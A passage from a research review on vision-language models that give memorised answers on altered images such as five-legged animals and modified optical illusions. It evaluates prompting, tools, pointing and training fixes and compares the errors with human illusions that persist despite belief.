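| GPT-5 Mini | 89.26% → 60.33% | 6.78% → 41.40% | 48.0% → 50.9% | 99.17% → 95.87% | 32.64% → 58.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.33% → 38.84% | 41.07% → 63.97% | 50.7% → 51.4% | 92.56% → 89.26% | 75.45% → 73.55% |
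| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.69% → 58.68% | 22.98% → 51.24% | 50.3% → 55.0% | 100% → 95.04% | 50.50% → 55.95% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.21% → 65.29% | 2.23% → 22.89% | 48.2% → 44.1% | 100% → 100% | 15.62% → 55.70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.57% → 38.02% | 17.36% → 30.66% | 14.5% → 34.3% | 84.30% → 99.17% | 6.86% → 11.57% |

The instruction changed GPT-5's default answer without making it any better at telling original illusions from altered ones. GPT-5 went from nearly always answering "same" to mostly answering "different", and its average score over the two kinds of figure dropped by 10 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction switched GPT-5 from recalling answers to analysing the picture, and that the model could see the differences all along. But a model that had begun to compare the targets would do well on both kinds of figure.

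The new default of answering "different" applied only to figures with inducers, since GPT-5 still got every pair of equal targets right when nothing surrounded them. The wording of the instruction may explain the new default. Someone told to judge an Ebbinghaus figure by direct perception could take that as a question about how the circles look, and the textbook answer is that one looks bigger. The Claude models Watanabe tested made a similar switch when the question changed from how a figure is to how it looks.

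Qwen3-VL-32B's results show that an instruction can improve the comparison itself. On bare lines and circles, without inducers, the instruction raised the model's accuracy on unequal targets by 40 points, and it still got all the equal ones right. But on the famous figures, which include inducers, its average accuracy fell slightly.

With the instruction, three small Qwen models improved on both the original and the altered illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had contradicted itself on nearly half of its question pairs, gained the most. It still averaged 34.3%, less than it would have scored by calling every pair the same, so much of its gain could come from contradicting itself less often.

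### Marks on the picture

Sun and colleagues also drew alignment marks or measuring grids over the size illusions, which should make it easier to compare two lengths. Accuracy on the original illusions rose for 13 of the 15 models, and the average change across all 15 was a gain of about 6 points. On the altered illusions, accuracy fell for the same 13 models, and the average change was a loss of 5.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.13 points on the originals and lost 17.85 on the altered illusions.

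The two remaining models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did worse on the originals and slightly better on the altered figures. So the two scores moved in opposite directions for every model, as they would if the marks changed only the default answer. The marks made most models more likely to answer "same".

Sun and colleagues suggest that the marks helped the models match the figure to one they had memorised. That is plausible, because books and web pages often add guide lines to an illusion to show that the two lines are equal. A model trained on such pictures could take the guide lines themselves as a sign that the answer is "same".

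### Two pictures side by side

Showing the normal picture next to the altered one lets a model compare the two instead of counting. This didn't help in VLMBias, where o4-mini, the best of the five models, detected the extra leg in only 15.38% of the pairs.

In a test on PriVE-Bench, Sun, Tu and colleagues gave eight models the original and the altered image together, without saying which was which, and asked them to compare the feature in question. Seven of the eight did better than with the altered image alone. GPT-5 gained 7.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.7.

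| What differs in the altered image | Altered image alone | Both images | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expected part is missing | 52.8% | 35.4% | −17.4 |
| The number of parts or objects | 17.0% | 29.1% | +12.1 |
| A fashion logo or monogram | 29.5% | 39.4% | +9.9 |
| A feature of a common object | 53.9% | 66.5% | +12.6 |
| One region of a brain scan | 34.6% | 42.4% | +7.8 |

For counting, the bias rate fell by 20.3 points, but accuracy rose by only 12.1. The rest of the drop came from answers that became unclear or wrong in another way. Removing the background from VLMBias images similarly turned many familiar answers into miscounts.

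Every model except GPT-5 became worse at reporting missing parts. InternVL3.5-8B's score fell from 31.0% to 1.2%. Sun, Tu and colleagues suggest that the complete object in the original made the normal version more prominent. A model might also have mixed up the two images and reported a part that only one of them contained.

These gains may overstate how well the models compared the pictures. The two pictures always differed, as in VLMBias, so a model could score higher merely by assuming a difference.

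### Labelled examples

Language models often do a task better after seeing a few worked examples. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a normal four-legged animal and an altered five-legged one, each labelled with its number of legs, before asking about a new animal. They then added that someone had verified the labels. In the last version, they also hinted that the new animal had an unusual number of legs.

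| Prompt | GPT-4.1, right | GPT-4.1, usual number | o4-mini, right | o4-mini, usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 9.52% | 79.67% | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| Two labelled examples | 25.27% | 70.70% | 1.84% | 80.51% |
| The same, with "verified" labels | 23.81% | 72.53% | 2.57% | 77.94% |
| The same, with the hint | 60.81% | 30.40% | 8.30% | 13.04% |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 but hardly helped o4-mini. Some of o4-mini's replies contained doubts about the labels, even though the prompt described them as verified. Vo and colleagues connect this to o4-mini's training as a reasoning model, but testing one model of each kind isn't enough to establish that.

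The hint makes the difference between the models clearer. It practically rules out the usual number of legs, and o4-mini mostly stopped giving that number, but about 79% of its answers were then wrong in some other way. Its tendency to report a normal animal had hidden its difficulty counting legs.

GPT-4.1's gain is also hard to interpret. One of its two examples had five legs, and so did 68 of the 91 animals in the test. A model that copied "five" from the example every time would have scored about 75%. Vo and colleagues report these results only for altered animals, so they don't show whether GPT-4.1 would have started reporting five legs on normal dogs.

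### Longer reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the amount varies by question. Vo and colleagues compared the length of this reasoning with accuracy for o3, o4-mini and Grok 4. Accuracy first rose with length, to about 40%, and then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so the longest reasoning produced fewer familiar answers but more errors of other kinds. o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

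Vo and colleagues describe the decline in accuracy with longer reasoning as overthinking, but they didn't control how long the models reasoned. Models tend to reason longer about questions they find hard, so the hardest questions would have both the longest reasoning and the lowest accuracy even if the extra reasoning did no harm. The type of question could also explain part of the rise in accuracy, since reasoning models did much better on chess pieces than on animals.

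Alzahrani and colleagues ran a cleaner test by asking four open models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Gemma 4, the same questions with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points in multiple choice and 4.6 points in sentence completion. The models could write up to 16,384 tokens, so the length limit is unlikely to explain the small gain. Reasoning in text can only help if the model gets the relevant detail from the picture.

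### Cropping and zooming

With image tools, a model can take a second look at the picture. In ChatGPT, o4-mini could write Python code to crop or enlarge an image before answering. Vo and colleagues compared this version with o4-mini without tools, using only the largest VLMBias images because ChatGPT limited how many questions they could ask. Accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%, or by 1.9 points. (They also mention a gain of 4.83 points, but that compares the largest images with all three sizes.)

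The gain was small partly because o4-mini used the tools on only 29.66% of the questions. It used them on 47.32% of the invented grids, 10.87% of the logos and 6.82% of the illusions. The model may skip the tools when it recognises something familiar, such as an Adidas shoe, and already has an answer.

When o4-mini did use the tools, its accuracy averaged 51.59%. It chose when to use them and may have chosen questions it could answer more easily, so the tools didn't necessarily double its accuracy. Their limits are clearer on the animal questions, where the model used them 39.56% of the time but got only 8.33% of those questions right. Multiplying the two figures gives 3.3%, which is its accuracy on all the animal questions, so it apparently got none right without tools. Even after working on the image with code, it gave the usual number of legs 79.17% of the time.

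Sun, Tu and colleagues prepared the close-ups themselves rather than leaving the choice to the model. Each model received either a crop of the altered region or the full picture with an enlarged view of that region added. The crops raised GPT-5's average accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 10.1, and the enlarged views raised them by 4.2 and 11.8 points, respectively. For the six open models, the crops lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points and the enlarged views by 3.0.

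Close-ups helped most when the model could answer by looking at one spot. Averaged over all eight models, crops raised accuracy by 4.4 points for features of common objects, such as an unusual colour, and enlarged views raised it by 5.3 points for brain scans. Both lowered accuracy on counting, by at least 3.1 points. In a close-up of a dog, each leg is bigger, but the model still has to keep track of them all, and they are still recognisable as a dog's legs.

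These close-ups are probably better than those a model would produce on its own, because the researchers already knew where the alteration was. A model would have to find the fifth leg before zooming in on it.

For classic illusions, preparing the image has worked much better. Zha and colleagues' system combines edited figures with special instructions. Their reported scores amount to a sensitivity of about 81 points, so the system did more than change the default answer. But it was designed for classic illusions and may not help with a picture of a five-legged dog.

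### Models trained to point

Some developers train models to mark objects in an image by giving their coordinates. Vo and colleagues tested three such models, Moondream-2B (2 billion parameters) and two versions of Molmo (7 billion and 72 billion). The three models averaged 36.02% accuracy on VLMBias, compared with 17.05% for the five commercial models. Their average bias rate was 34.50%, less than half that of the commercial models.

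| Task | Five commercial models | Moondream-2B | Molmo-7B | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 74.36% | 45.79% | 48.90% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 16.91% | 19.57% | 9.18% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 55.00% | 59.58% | 36.25% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 35.07% | 24.31% | 36.81% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 1.79% | 60.71% | 53.57% |
| Optical illusions, originals included | 50.87% | 49.75% | 54.29% | 56.06% |
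| Invented grids | 22.44% | 0.00% | 4.46% | 13.99% |

Moondream's counting function returns only a list of coordinates, one for each object, and Vo and colleagues took the length of the list as the answer. To answer "four" for a five-legged dog, the model would have to leave one leg off the list. It never states a number directly, which would be the easiest way for it to give a memorised answer.

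The Molmo models can either point or answer directly, and they pointed only about half the time. The wording of the question made a large difference. They pointed in 63.18% of cases and were 45.29% accurate when the prompt was of the form "Count the legs", compared with 38.87% and 29.49% when it asked how many legs there were. The commercial models differed by only 1.20 points between the two wordings.

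The two Molmo models got 82.78% and 90.11% right on the animal questions where they pointed. The models decided when to point, as o4-mini did with its tools, so these questions may not be comparable with the rest. Pointing also has limits on crowded pictures. When Molmo-7B pointed at chess pieces, its accuracy was 7.83%, below its overall score of 24.31%.

Pointing didn't help with illusions, where the three models stayed near the 50% that a model would get by ignoring the alterations. This is understandable, because comparing two lengths doesn't depend on finding objects. The models also did badly on the invented grids, where they must first locate a particular cell.

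This is the largest improvement on the animals in any of these tests, but Molmo and Moondream differ from GPT-4.1 in much more than pointing. A stricter test would compare the same model trained with and without pointing data, and would include normal animals to check that the model doesn't find extra legs on those too.

### Larger models

Vo and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of two open families. In both families, the larger model gave the familiar answer more often.

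| Model | Parameters | Right | Familiar answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12 billion | 12.15% | 58.96% | 28.89% |
| Pixtral Large | 124 billion | 13.60% | 72.31% | 14.09% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 16.62% | 52.56% | 30.82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 billion | 13.87% | 67.94% | 18.19% |

They interpret this as evidence that models with more knowledge are more biased. The difference looks less serious in the last column, which is calculated from the other two. Accuracy barely changed with size, and the larger models mainly gave the familiar answer where the smaller ones made some other mistake.

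By contrast, CounterCount, by Alzahrani and colleagues, found that larger models in most open families were more accurate on the altered pictures and gave the familiar number less often. Gemma 3 was the exception. The results may differ because CounterCount mostly tests newer models and uses small numbers, which make a larger model's better counting more likely to affect its answers. Size alone evidently doesn't determine how much a model relies on its prior.

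### Training on altered pictures

The VLMBias scores of Google's Pro models rose by about 50 points, much more than any instruction raised scores on that test set. The scores alone don't show whether the developers changed the training data, the vision encoder or the way the models reason.

Sun and colleagues propose training models to avoid this failure. A model would get the same question about an original figure and an altered one, and would have to reverse its answer when the alteration makes the opposite answer correct. VI-Probe could supply the images, but Sun and colleagues don't test the idea.

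With such pairs, training can reward a model only when both answers are right, so that a default answer gets no reward. If each answer were rewarded separately, a model that always said "same" would still be right half the time on a pair of Ebbinghaus figures, one with equal circles and one with unequal circles. When both answers must be right, always saying "same" and always saying "different" both fail. Training on altered figures alone wouldn't have this effect, since the model could learn to say "different" whenever it recognised a famous illusion, which would be much the same change that the VI-Probe instruction produced in GPT-5.

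Even paired training could teach something too narrow. A model might learn to compare circles inside rings but still miss a difference in length between two lines with arrowheads. It might learn that dogs in test pictures can have five legs but still report four wheels on every car. To check for this, researchers would have to leave some kinds of image out of the training and test the model on both normal and altered versions of them. The normal versions matter because a model trained on many strange animals could start to misreport ordinary ones, and nearly all the dogs in the pictures it is given in use will have four legs.

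## How this differs from human illusions that persist against belief

Instructions and training can change a model's answer, just as measuring the two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure can change a person's. After measuring, the person will say that the lines are equal, but one will still look longer to them.

This is recalcitrant perception. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, gives another example, the Ames room. Its distorted shape makes a person on one side look much bigger than a person on the other, even to someone who built the room. He distinguishes this from ordinary stubbornness, a refusal to change one's mind, because the builder already has the right belief and still can't make the two people look the same size. Similarly, someone on a high glass floor can stay afraid while believing that the floor is safe.

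### Why knowing the truth doesn't change how the lines look

Pylyshyn's explanation is that an early part of vision is *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that it cannot use what the viewer believes. A process is penetrable if changing a person's beliefs changes its output in a way that makes sense given those beliefs. Solving a crossword is penetrable, because someone who learns that the answer is an animal will try different words. Early vision works out the shapes of surfaces from the signals reaching the eyes, and no belief about the Müller-Lyer lines changes the result.

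On this account, beliefs can influence perception at two points. They can direct attention before early vision operates and affect how the person identifies its output. Recognising someone as Ms Jones, for example, may depend on knowing where she is likely to be.

Early vision still follows complicated rules, but they are built in and may conflict with good reasoning. Pylyshyn reprints a figure by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa that shows a partly hidden shape beside regular octagons. A person reasoning from the neighbouring shapes would guess that the hidden one is an octagon, but people see an irregular shape continuing behind the cover.

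A published reply, *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), accepts only part of the conclusion. It argues that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that most theories about the role of knowledge address.

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, defend a broader claim about all of visual perception, not only early vision. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, desires and similar states change what people see, and they argue that none gives compelling evidence. In one study, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. The effect disappeared when other researchers told participants that the backpack held monitoring equipment. The original participants had probably guessed the experiment's purpose and adjusted their estimates.

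In another case, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away. A later study found this effect when people took nonvisual factors into account, but not when they reported how far away the target looked. So people's reports can change even when how the target looks stays the same. This is also a problem for research on models, since most of the evidence about them consists of reports.

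### The two conflicts side by side

| | Person who has measured the original Müller-Lyer lines | Model that recites when shown an altered version |
|---|---|---|
| What the image supports | The lines are equal | The lines are unequal |
| Stored knowledge | These lines are equal | The lines in the famous figure are equal |
| Answer about how the lines look | One looks longer (the illusion) | One looks longer (correct) |
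| Answer about how the lines are | They are equal (correct) | They are equal (wrong) |

A person still sees an illusion after learning that it is false, while the model's knowledge of a famous illusion overrides a correct reading of the image. The two cases can therefore look like opposites. The last two rows match the usual error of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in the tests by Shinozaki and colleagues.

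But the person's knowledge comes from measuring these particular lines, while the model has only learned something about the original figure and applies it to a figure where it is false. Pylyshyn would call this a mistake of identification, and he agrees that knowledge affects identification in people. The mistake doesn't require an unusual relation between perception and belief.

A person who sees an illusion also perceives one thing while believing another, and can report both. The model would be a true reverse of this only if it kept a correct reading of the image while giving a wrong answer.

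### Whether a model has separate stages for perception and belief

Open models do have something like a separate perceptual stage. In the designs described earlier, the vision encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with the question, and the language model sends nothing back to the encoder. Stating in the prompt that two lines are equal therefore doesn't change the encoder's output. This separation is stricter than the one between belief and early vision in humans, because the prompt can't direct the encoder's attention either.

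This doesn't make the encoder's output a correct appearance. Training may have taught the encoder to represent an original and an altered illusion in much the same way. Even if the output preserves the difference, it is spread across a sequence of vectors that later layers still have to use. The linear probes don't settle this, because researchers can extract information that the model may not use.

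A separate belief stage is harder to find in these models. The language model processes image and text vectors together in every layer, using the same weights that store what it has learned about famous illusion figures. When Golovanevsky and colleagues steered models between an object's usual colour and the colour in the picture, they changed the same activations in both directions. This suggests that two sources of information compete to determine the answer, rather than a stage of seeing being followed by a stage of believing. Both their experiments and the probes used animals and everyday objects, so neither shows what happens inside a model given an altered illusion.

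Sun and colleagues reject the idea of a single cause, and their results further limit the comparison with human illusions. A model that can't detect the difference between two lines even without arrowheads has no correct reading for memory to displace. The best candidate for the reverse of recalcitrant perception is a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which detected nearly all the differences between bare lines but almost none once arrowheads were added. Its answers fit that description, but there is no evidence yet that its internal processing does.

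### When the illusion answer survives the truth

Some models also give answers that resemble recalcitrant perception. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 usually still gave the illusion answer after Watanabe told them the truth, but they also gave it for some control images that produce no illusion in people. The same model can therefore give answers that seem to follow an illusion in one picture and recite an illusion absent from another.

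When an illusion persists in people despite what they believe, it is evidence about vision because they see it whether or not they have read about the figure. The models, however, were almost certainly trained on descriptions of the figure. Textbooks explain that the lines are equal but look unequal, so a model told that the lines are equal may simply complete the explanation. Watanabe notes the resemblance to Pylyshyn's cognitive impenetrability but leaves the question open.

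Haiku's results favour the explanation based on learned descriptions. Its answers followed the inducers on average only when it could reason before answering, whereas people see the Müller-Lyer illusion without deliberating. This argument doesn't apply to Sonnet, which followed the inducers perfectly on the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures even without reasoning.

Sonnet's answers about the Ponzo figure fit neither human-like vision nor textbook recitation well. Either should have led it to prefer the illusion side, but when it named a side, it showed no consistent preference for that one. Pylyshyn lists the Ponzo figure with the Müller-Lyer as an illusion that persists after people measure the lines. The drawings may be partly responsible for Sonnet's result, because some of Watanabe's versions may produce only a weak illusion, and he didn't test them on people.

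Watanabe's warning not to be fooled by appearances reduced the models' illusion answers, but it wouldn't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal to a person. The warning might, however, lead a person to think the question is about the physical fact, and the models may have taken it the same way.

### Trick playing cards

People can also report what they expect instead of what is in front of them. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students five playing cards each. One to four of each student's cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts.

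The students looked through a tachistoscope, a device that shows a picture for a brief, precisely timed period. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After each exposure, the students reported everything they saw or thought they saw. A card counted as recognised when a student described it correctly twice in a row.

On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7% of the trick cards by one second. Bruner and Postman describe three kinds of reaction that students had before recognising a trick card.

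| Reaction | Example | Students who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Calling a red six of spades an ordinary six of spades or six of hearts | 27 of 28 |
| Compromise | Calling a red six of spades purple | 50% for red trick cards, 11% for black ones |
| Disruption | Losing track of the suit or colour altogether | 16 of 28 |

Dominance closely resembles a prior-matching answer. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in succession. In six instances, a student gave dominance responses to a card for more than 50 exposures and never recognised it. During disruption, one student said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" This reaction has no obvious parallel in the tests of models, because the models mostly gave a definite answer, whether or not it was right.

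The compromise answers are the best evidence that expectation affected more than the name students gave the card, because they reported a colour that was neither the real one nor the expected one. The paint was slightly off, but the normal red cards had the same paint, and only 15% of students gave compromise answers to those. Even so, colours are hard to make out in such short exposures. Pylyshyn cites the experiment as part of the evidence for the view he opposes. He argues that effects of expectation generally arise in attention or identification and leave early vision unchanged.

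Experience with trick cards helped. Students needed 360 milliseconds when a trick card was the first card they saw, 230 after one earlier trick card and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards didn't help, since the figure after those was 420 milliseconds. (These numbers are hard to reconcile with an overall average of 114, because at most half of the trick cards came after two or more others.)

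The experiment is old, and its entry in FORRT's database of replications, *ON THE PERCEPTION OF INCONGRUITY*, lists one replication, with a mixed outcome. In that replication, Horner and Tung (2011) found results "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities", so the slower recognition of trick cards may need a different explanation.

Expectation influenced people most when they had very little time, both in this experiment and when Vo and colleagues showed people five-legged animals. A model, by contrast, can use the image vectors throughout its answer. But if those vectors represent the fifth leg poorly, the model may be in much the same position as a person who only glimpsed the animal.

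### The hollow face

A hollow mask shows that human expectations can override the input even when the viewer has plenty of time to look. Seen from the inside, the mask looks like a normal, convex face. The slight difference between the two eyes' images signals that the mask is hollow, but the illusion persists until the viewer is within about a metre. *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (Gregory, 1997) attributes this to stored knowledge that faces are convex.

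The illusion also persists when the viewer knows that the mask is hollow and understands why it looks convex. Gregory concludes that people have two largely separate kinds of knowledge, perceptual and conceptual. Perceptual knowledge has to work in a fraction of a second, while conceptual decisions may take minutes or years. The hollow face therefore combines the two cases compared earlier. Stored knowledge about faces displaces a correct reading of the input, and the resulting appearance persists even when the viewer's belief is correct.

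Knowledge of faces probably explains only part of the hollow-face illusion. Hill and Johnston (2007), in *The hollow-face illusion*, conclude from six experiments that people tend to see ambiguous shapes as convex, and that this tendency is much stronger for familiar objects. The illusion is weaker when a hollow mask is upside down, which supports a role for familiarity. But Rogers and Hughes (2023), in *The turn of the dice*, point out that most hollow moulds of unfamiliar objects also look convex.

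Not everyone experiences the hollow-face illusion under all conditions. Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012), in *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, showed 23 people a computer-generated hollow mask, and only 12 reported seeing its nose point towards them in more than half of the trials.

*Dissociation of perception and action unmasked by the hollow-face illusion* (Króliczak, Heard and colleagues, 2006) offers a human parallel to the linear probes. The experimenters attached small magnets to the forehead or cheek of a hollow mask, and eight people marked on paper where each magnet seemed to be. Their marks and slow pointing movements followed the illusion. But when they quickly flicked at a magnet, their hands went towards its true position, which for the forehead was about 7 centimetres behind where they saw it. Their brains had correct depth information that guided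 the fast movements but was missing from what they reported seeing.

This is better evidence than a probe gives, because the person's own movements used the information. But the experiment was small, and participants missed the magnet in about half of the flicks. A lens over one eye also weakened their depth signals enough to preserve the illusion at arm's length. An earlier study of pointing found that the hand followed the illusion, which Króliczak and colleagues attribute to the slower movements in that study.

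### What a second look changes

Gregory observes that if belief determined perception, people would be "blind to the unusual", which would be dangerous. A model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog has a similar problem. People sometimes make the same mistake, but they can usually correct it by looking again.

The closest human counterpart to the models' error is Ullman's example of people who glance at an altered checker shadow and say "oh I know this one". On a closer look, they would feel misled, though not by their eyes, because they had mistaken the image for the original illusion and repeated what they knew about it. Comparing the squares is enough to correct the mistake.

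A closer look can also correct some perceptual illusions. Koessler and Hill (2015) note in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion* that a hollow mask looks hollow from close up, even with one eye shut. Rogers and Hughes had several dozen volunteers walk towards a pair of hollow dice, which look solid from a distance. With both eyes open, people typically began to see the hollow shape at 100 to 150 centimetres. With one eye closed, most had to come within about 50 centimetres. But the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion keep looking unequal however carefully the viewer examines them.

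Models benefit much less than people do from an instruction to check again, as the small gains from double-check prompts showed. One reason may be that the instruction adds no visual information. When people look again, they move their eyes or step closer and receive new signals. When a model receives a second prompt about the same image, the encoder's output is normally unchanged. Cropping or enlarging the image produces new vectors, but this helped o4-mini only slightly.

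People are more likely than the models tested to correct themselves on a second look, but the difference is not absolute. Some of Bruner and Postman's students never recognised a trick card in dozens of exposures. A model that routinely enlarged an altered figure and compared its targets might correct itself as a person does.

### Whether a model "sees" an illusion

In the subtitle of his paper, Ullman writes that vision-language models "see illusions where there are none". He anticipates the objection that a model has no subjective sense of a gap between appearance and reality, and only produces text in response to an input. He prefers not to argue about subjective experience, and defends the word "illusion" on the grounds that it derives from words for mocking and deceiving, which he considers apt enough.

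A model could arguably see an illusion. Researchers rely on reports when they study people too, and Pylyshyn defines early vision by its function rather than its location in the brain. If part of a model served the same function, and arrowheads distorted its output as they distort human judgments of length, it might be reasonable to call that "seeing". Ullman himself notes that if a system could have learned many different algorithms but is fooled by the same illusions as people, it may have learned to process images in a similar way.

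Firestone and Scholl use "seeing" to include conscious experience, and no text answer can establish that a model has any. Even leaving experience aside, reports are weaker evidence in models than in people, because people can report an illusion they have never heard of, while models have learned from descriptions of the famous ones. Some models also describe images they never received.

For altered illusions, "seeing an illusion" is misleading because GPT-4o's usual mistake was about the physical fact. Someone fooled by the original Ebbinghaus figure has a false visual experience. Saying that a model "reports an illusion" describes what it did without implying that it had such an experience. Zha and colleagues write that models are "similarly susceptible" to illusions but through a "qualitatively different mechanism". The evidence from altered figures supports the claim about mechanism much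 better than the claim about susceptibility.

Researchers could separately test whether inducers ever distort a model's judgment of size, without asking it how anything looks. Firestone and Scholl recommend tasks in which success depends directly on perception. For example, a model could choose from a row of plain lines the one that matches a Müller-Lyer line in length. It could not work out which line to choose from textbook descriptions of the illusion. If the arrowheads distorted its estimate, it would choose a line that was too long or too short. If it always chose the right length but still said that the Müller-Lyer lines looked unequal, that description probably came from text.
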